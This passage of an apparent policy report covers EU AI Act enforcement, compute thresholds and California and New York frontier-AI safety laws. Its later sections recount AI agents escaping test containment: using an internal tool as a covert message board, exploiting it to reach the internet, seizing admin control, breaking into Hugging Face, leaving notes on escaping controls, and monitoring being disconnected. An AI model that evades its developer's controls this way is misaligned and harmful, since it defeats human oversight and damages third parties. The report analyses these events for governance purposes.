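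The AI Office also had to consider incidents that came to light later. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. The Act requires companies to report without undue delay, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. On 11 September he warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, and told developers to "get their house in order". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from both companies.

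In November the Commission pressed the two companies for more detail. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the Commission asked about every time a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. The panel, made up of independent experts who advise on enforcement, contributed some of the questions. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

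*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. Four months into enforcement, the Commission had moved from talks to written demands but had not yet publicly accused either company of breaking the Act.

The two companies may have a good legal defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. However, Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. The answer may depend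 on whether the model in each incident was already on the EU market.

This dispute also affects how far the code can bind its signatories. They promise to manage risk during development, and to continue developing a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. If the exclusion covers the incidents, a signatory could break that promise without breaching the Act, and the Commission would have no basis for a fine. Compliance with that part of the code would then depend on reputation and goodwill, and Meta's claim that the code goes beyond the Act would look stronger.

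Staffing may limit enforcement as much as the law does. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. By comparison, American bank examiners work year-round inside each of the largest banks. The AI Office has tried to widen its sources of information with a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a developer's model, both announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

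Political pressure could also discourage the Commission from imposing large fines. Most of the companies with the strongest models are American, and after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned of serious consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of several organisations that urged the Commission to use its new powers, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to influence how the rules are enforced for years.

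### The disinformation code as a precedent

The EU has already made one voluntary code for technology companies part of a binding system. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed its Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. They promised, among other things, to make political advertising more transparent and to act against fake accounts, though no law required them to. When the Commission assessed the code in 2020, it found the companies' reports too inconsistent to show whether they were keeping their promises.

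A much more detailed version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 measures. EU lawmakers were then completing the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. The code gave platforms a way to show they were dealing with one of those risks.

Twitter left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, replied that the company's obligations remained because the new law would apply to it from that August. The Commission opened formal proceedings against Twitter, by then called X, in December 2023. Two years later it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. The pending X.AI Holdings case appears to challenge that fine.

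The Commission fined X for breaching the Digital Services Act, not for leaving the EU's disinformation code. But two of the three breaches concerned advertising and access for researchers, which the code also covered. Leaving ended X's voluntary commitments on those subjects but not its legal duties. We cannot tell whether staying would have prevented the fine, because a signatory with the same verification badges and advertising archive would also have broken the law.

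In February 2025 the Commission recognised the disinformation code under the Digital Services Act, effective that July. The code became a benchmark for judging how platforms handle disinformation, and independent auditors now check each year whether the largest signatories keep their commitments. Before this took effect, some companies reduced their commitments. Google, for example, told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checking to its search results or YouTube videos, and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments.

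The AI code could face the same problem. Companies signed it in 2025, before the Commission could fine them, but they will consider any revised version knowing that it can. A developer that finds a measure burdensome now has more reason to resist it. The AI code has some protection that the disinformation code lacked in 2018, because binding duties have backed it almost from the start and a developer that withdrew would still have to meet them.

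### Can the code keep up with safety research?

The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The office may propose updates sooner in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the Act. Two years is a long time in this field, since in the code's first year alone AI agents went from appearing in risk scenarios to causing real break-ins.

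An update does not automatically bind existing signatories. The Commission will send them the new text and invite them to sign again, and they may withdraw at any time. This gives developers some bargaining power over revisions, since a stricter code that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all refused to sign would be of little use. But the Commission could weaken that power by judging the new version adequate and then asking those who refused it to explain how their own measures compare, as it already does with companies outside the code.

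Much of the code can adapt without an update because it uses open-ended terms. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework and state-of-the-art tests, so if researchers find a more reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its abilities, a signatory that keeps using the old method may fall short of its commitment. These terms also make compliance harder to predict, because researchers disagree about which methods work and a company may learn that its tests are out of date only when the AI Office objects to them.

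Signatories and officials settle some of these questions in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, officials explained how developers can study the use of a model after release to learn things about its risks that earlier tests cannot show. They also gave the advice on marginal-risk clauses. The meeting did not change the text of the code, but it gave signatories a clearer idea of what officials expect. The American bank regulators' answers to frequently asked questions had a similar effect in 2014. The Taskforce can meet several times a year, so it is much quicker than a formal review. But its members are signatories, so a company that has not signed, such as Meta, has less opportunity to influence interpretations that may later affect it.

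Harmonised standards would give companies more certainty than the code, and lawmakers expected them to replace it eventually, but delays so far suggest this will take a long time. Standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, were so late that lawmakers postponed the duties on these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule, even though the code was about ten weeks late. This suggests that soft law is faster to produce, though the standards bodies had to cover a wider range of products.

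No measure in the code has yet changed in response to new knowledge about AI safety, and the Commission still publishes the July 2025 text as the current version. According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Virkkunen maintained after the 2026 break-ins that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents. She may be right, since providers of the most advanced models already had to address the risk of loss of control. The incidents have so far left the code unchanged, though they have changed what officials ask companies and perhaps what companies do.

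Containment during testing is the clearest candidate for revision. If the Commission concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic followed the code and their models still escaped, the measures were too weak and the AI Office will have a reason to propose stricter ones. If it concludes that the companies neglected measures they had promised to carry out, the remedy is to enforce the code, and the text may not need to change.

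## Training-compute thresholds in guidelines and laws

The EU's heaviest duties on AI developers depend largely on how much computation went into training a model. Training-compute thresholds appear in an EU regulation, European Commission guidelines, a revoked US presidential order, and state laws in California and New York. The history of these thresholds shows how easily governments can revise each kind of text when the technology changes.

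### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. Engineers usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications of numbers with decimal points. The usual estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The factor is six because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

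Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold. A developer could reach 10²⁶ operations by training a model with 500 billion parameters on about 34 trillion tokens.

This formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and they have to count the operations spent on those attempts too. Developers can also calculate the total from the hardware they used. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations if they run at 40% of capacity for 90 days. An outsider can't make the same calculation without knowing how many chips the developer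 used and for how long.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted to regulate the most capable models, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. Developers plan their computing budgets before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether a law based on training compute will apply. Larger training runs had also tended to produce more capable models. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the main reason for using compute thresholds is that compute is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

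A high threshold also spares most of the industry the extra burden. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

### How an interim American figure became state law

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. The threshold was to apply only until the commerce secretary defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the secretary then had to keep up to date. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

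The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that used the same figure in September 2024. It had not finalized the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's Senate Bill 1047 also used the 10²⁶ threshold, combined with a training cost of more than $100 million, and would have let a state agency redefine the covered models from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) recounts that Newsom later signed a narrower law, SB 53. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold and took effect in January 2026.

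SB 53 counts compute from both the original training run and later modifications, including reinforcement learning, toward its threshold. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold, and changing it would also require the state's legislature to amend the law.

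The American compute threshold therefore outlasted the order that introduced it, but it is now slower to change. Under Biden's order, one cabinet secretary could have revised it after consulting a few colleagues, whereas changing it now requires votes in both houses of two state legislatures.

### The EU's threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act makes the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations binding law. The Commission presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which brings the additional duties described in the previous section. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

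The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a binding measure that adjusts details of a law. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update. The Commission consults national experts and adopts the text. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. This is much quicker than amending the Act, but either institution can still block the change.

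### The Commission's guidelines

The AI Act gives no compute figure for the lower category of general-purpose models, whose providers have lighter duties on documentation and copyright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* supplied one on 18 July 2025. According to CADE's summary, a model generally falls into the category if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video.

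This threshold covers quite small models. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens of text would just cross it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's eight examples have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The threshold is only indicative, though. For example, a model that exceeds it but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

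The Commission also had to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains that the Act mentions such companies without specifying the conditions. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a hospital software company could use up to 10²⁵ to adapt it without taking on a provider's duties. A company that can't find out the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead.

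Most businesses can easily tell how the one-third rule applies to them, since few use nearly that much compute. But the rule is a poor measure of danger, because someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.

Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* calls the guidelines non-binding, and the Commission accepts that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission uses the guidelines to direct its enforcement, so under *Dansk Rørindustri* it would have to explain any decision to pursue a company that modified a model using less than a third of the original model's training compute. A court would not be bound by that threshold.

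The Commission can revise the guidelines by itself, and it has already quickly changed a threshold that is not in a statute. Its consultation draft set the lower threshold at 10²² operations. The Commission took comments from 22 April to 22 May 2025, and eight weeks later it published the final version, which raised the threshold to 10²³. Orrick, which compared the two texts, expects the guidelines to keep changing as the technology does.

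### Frontier models below the American threshold

When Biden signed his order, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was meant to exceed the training compute of any existing model. Three years later, some of the best models still fall below it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the statement that many models used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning.

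The EU would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but California would not class it as a frontier model, however capable it was. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer in California, because one model above the threshold is enough and Kaplan wrote of most models rather than all. But the duties that attach to each new frontier model would not apply to a model below the threshold. The law would not apply to a competitor that kept every model below 10²⁶ operations.

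The two jurisdictions also count training compute differently. The Commission includes the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, while California's definition lists only the original training run and later modifications. Developers often train small models on text generated by larger ones, so the same model could have quite different totals under the two definitions.

Regulators can't easily check these totals from outside. According to Kaplan, public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* repeats a guess of about 10²⁷ for Claude Mythos, based on Anthropic's overall chip supply, and notes that reliable figures for recent models are hard to find. Kaplan's post doesn't show whether that guess was wrong. But if specialists' estimates can be off by several times, a threshold depends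 heavily on what developers report.

### How quickly the compute for a given capability falls

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of capability. Individual tests are no use for measuring this over long periods because models soon score close to 100%, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place every model on a single scale of capability.

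They then assumed that capability = k × log(compute) + b, where k measures how much capability increases with compute and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

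The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because of k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold annual gain, and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable, their central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of threefold to fortyfold. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which they lacked the data to test.

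The table applies these rates to a capability that first required 10²⁶ operations.

| Annual efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (low end) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 6× (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 9× (alternative estimate) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 50× (high end) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

At the central rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training compute today will need 10²⁵ in about 15 months. At the highest rate, the compute it needs would fall below the Commission's threshold for ordinary general-purpose models within two years.

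Other analysts disagree about the rate. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much faster one, at least for developers catching up to the leaders, while *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the standard estimates of training efficiency as misleading. Kaplan's disclosure does not give a rate, but it comes from someone with access to a leading developer's records, and it makes the top row of the table (no gain) hard to believe.

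At these rates, the longer a text takes to revise, the more outdated its threshold becomes. If California's Department of Technology recommends a new figure by January 2027 and the legislature acts that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. Over those two years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 36-fold at the central rate. It would fall sixfold if the Commission took a year to complete a delegated act, and about 1.6-fold if guidelines were revised in three months.

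### Should the number go up or down?

In the autumn of 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that compliance costs would favour well-funded laboratories over smaller developers, and estimated that the leading models used about 10²⁷ operations in training, 100 times the threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

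A rough calculation supports part of the objection. A chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, would take about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵ operations. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. Many start-ups can raise that much. But the figures Kaplan published four days after Sacks spoke undercut the claim that frontier models use close to 10²⁷ operations, and a threshold near that level would miss most of Anthropic's frontier models.

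This dispute reflects two different aims. Lawmakers who want to regulate only the leading companies should raise the threshold as those companies spend more on training. Lawmakers who want to cover every model that could, say, help an attacker shut down a power grid should lower it, because such a model needs less compute every year. A fixed threshold therefore gradually becomes too low for the first aim and too high for the second. Regular revision can serve the first aim, but it won't serve the second for long. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, after four years the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁶ to below 10²³, where it would cover a great many harmless models.

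### The case for a rough filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that they are crude. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful stand-in for risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) replies that this criticism overlooks the limited function thresholds should have. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes that function as an initial filter that selects models for closer scrutiny and some precautionary measures. On this view, regulators should never treat a model as too dangerous to release based on its training compute alone.

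When a threshold used as a filter catches a harmless model, the developer runs some tests and files some documents, and in the EU it can ask for an exemption. A dangerous model that the filter misses gets no further scrutiny. Calling a threshold a filter is therefore a more persuasive defence of one that is too low than of one that is too high, which favours the EU's lower figure over the American one. Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by giving it more computing time per question, which does not count towards the threshold.

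The burden of a threshold on a harmless model that exceeds it depends on what the law then requires. California and New York mainly require disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that transparency is no longer enough and that the government should test frontier models and block unsafe ones, much as it does with aircraft. If a start-up had to wait for government approval before every release, Sacks's complaint about costs would be much stronger than it is against a reporting duty.

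### Other ways to decide who is covered

A law could rely on capability tests instead, which would address the risk directly. The AI Act already relies on capabilities in principle, since compute only creates a presumption about them. With such tests, though, a developer would not know whether the law applied until it had trained the model, and might dispute the result. Better tools and instructions can raise a model's score, so the law would also have to specify how hard testers should try to raise it. The capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organisation METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A government could keep its tests classified, as a later section discusses, but companies would then find it even harder to predict the outcome.

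Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is easier to calculate. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and commit not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when compute grows, so a limit based on loss avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that pretraining loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. A legal limit would also require all developers to measure loss on the same text.

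Company-level triggers offer more certainty. California already reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which any company can check in its accounts. This test protects start-ups and doesn't become obsolete when algorithms improve, but it misses a laboratory that has billions in investment and nothing yet to sell. Lawmakers could instead look at a company's total computing resources. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, how much of their AI research AI systems carry out, and how well people oversee AI agents. Those numbers describe what a company can build, but accountants have no settled way to audit them.

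Under the AI Act, the Commission may also designate a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of business users. A company has little certainty about whether its model is covered until the Commission designates it, which makes the model's status almost completely certain. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months. It can also challenge the designation in the EU courts, which it could not do with a guideline, because a designation changes its legal position. Designation lets the Commission cover an efficient model without changing the threshold for everyone, but the AI Office has few staff and would first have to notice the model.

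### Revisions under way

Only California has a regular review with a set date. Its first recommendations are due within weeks, and Kaplan's figures give the Department of Technology an obvious reason to reconsider the 10²⁶ threshold. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy, so a change prompted by a developer's disclosure would fit the law's purpose. In November, the governor's office announced further steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Stricter standards would make the definition of a frontier model more important, because a company just below the threshold would avoid heavier obligations.

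Anthropic's draft federal bill would set a national training-compute threshold at one-tenth of the one in California and New York. A federal statute would give developers a single US threshold to plan around, but Congress would have to pass another law to change it unless it also let an agency make updates.

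## Company safety frameworks under California and New York law

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company writes its own promises, since the state does not set how safe a model must be, and the attorney general can sue a company that breaks them. Developers had been publishing such frameworks for more than two years before the law took effect, at first entirely by choice.

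### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards at each one. Anthropic said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models advanced faster than the safeguards. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three used the same basic method. They named a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tested their models for it, and set out the safeguards a model with that ability would need.

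Governments then asked other companies to do the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

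Nobody had the power to enforce these commitments. By March 2025, about a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, and the matter ended there. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes developers' voluntary commitments as the one that operates in practice for the most capable systems, but also the one with the weakest institutional design.

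### What SB 53 requires

The California Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*), and Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September. It was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. All of them must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must report serious incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. A company can be penalized for failing to comply with its own framework, which turns its policy into a legal duty.

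The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The company must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally.

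A duty to "describe" a practice is weak, because a company that rarely uses outside evaluators could arguably comply by saying so. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, summarised the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Companies can revise their frameworks without anyone's permission. They must review them at least once a year and send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. If a company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the state cannot reject the justification as unconvincing.

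The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company is following its framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban covers blog posts, interviews and testimony as well as the framework itself.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which BillTrack50 puts at up to $1 million. That maximum applies to each violation, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be 0.01% of a year's revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to 3%. The total in California might be much larger if a court counted each release or each day as a separate violation, but the law does not explain how to count violations.

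A breach of a framework is also hard to detect from outside the company. If a company promised to run a test for six weeks and stopped after four, only its staff might know. The law therefore protects employees who report safety violations, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, November 2025) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

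### How federal guidance can become state law

SB 53 gives guidance an unusually direct way to become binding. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules. The federal text need not require anyone to report to California, but it must set reporting standards at least roughly as strict as the state's and must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

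Suppose a federal agency asks developers, in voluntary guidance, to report serious incidents to it within ten days. Nobody can punish a developer for ignoring the guidance. California then designates the guidance, and a developer tells the state that it will follow it instead of the state rules. From then on, the developer satisfies California's reporting duty by meeting the federal standard. But if it reports an incident on day 12, it violates California law, even though the state's ordinary deadline is 15 days and the federal agency still cannot punish it.

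The federal route requires both the state's designation and the developer's declaration. The designation alone binds nobody, because developers can keep following the state's rules. A developer can also withdraw its declaration later. A company might still choose the federal route to avoid preparing two different reports on the same incident.

This arrangement could also keep outdated guidance in force if California's regulation names a specific version. If the regulation instead covers later versions automatically, a federal agency could change what California law requires by editing a document that never went through notice and comment. Federal officials might also hesitate to write ambitious guidance if they knew a state could attach penalties to it.

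### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced much of the text with language from California's law. The amendments dropped the ban and adopted California's requirement that developers publish a safety framework and follow it.

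| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must have a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
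| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The choice of department may matter more than the penalties. The Department of Financial Services supervises New York's banks and insurers, so its staff have long experience with the informal pressure that made the leveraged lending guidance effective. The new office can also make rules, so New York could adjust some reporting details without a vote in the legislature. But the office will have much less influence over developers than a bank supervisor has over banks.

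A lawsuit over a different law threatens both statutes. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undermine other disclosure laws. If a state could not require developers to publish safety frameworks, it would have trouble punishing them for breaking those frameworks, because they could stop publishing them.

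### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In the model's safety report, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company applied the rating without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

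Days later the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special safeguards to keep models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

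OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests had not shown that ability, and its internal safety advisers agreed. But the company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, which Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks alone.

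A court would first have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 gives no rule for interpreting a company's own policy. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they are also reluctant to impose penalties under unclear wording, which would favour OpenAI. The court would also have to decide whether OpenAI's clarification, which appeared in a safety report for one model, explained the framework or materially changed it. OpenAI had to publish a revised framework and a justification only if the change was material.

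No court has considered any of this. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not announced a case under SB 53 over the model.

The Midas Project's allegation depended on a rating that OpenAI had applied as a precaution. If OpenAI had waited for definitive evidence, its framework would not have called for the disputed safeguards, and the complaint would have been much weaker. A developer that mainly wants to avoid penalties therefore has an incentive to delay classifying its models as dangerous.

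### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to much more serious claims, but they rest mainly on older, broader laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives a chronology from one of the complaints, which draws on reports by OpenAI and METR. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased model in an environment without internet access. The agents could reach only an internal copy of Artifactory, a tool for storing software. They turned it into a covert message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May, and took administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI shut down the compromised copy on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took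 part, and KQED reports that they carried out more than 17,000 automated actions.

SB 53's incident rules fit these events badly. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The state's best argument would be that the agents deceived their developer. The law covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A secret message board looks like deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But the state would still have to connect the attack to a risk of mass casualties or enormous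 damage.

In a letter of 4 August, several attorneys general from other states told OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection law (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, 2026). They cited press reports that agents had left notes explaining how to escape OpenAI's controls, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first suit on 29 September. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the group argues OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. Its claim rests on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. OpenAI might answer that the agents acted by themselves, so LASST also cites another California law, in force since January,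 that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

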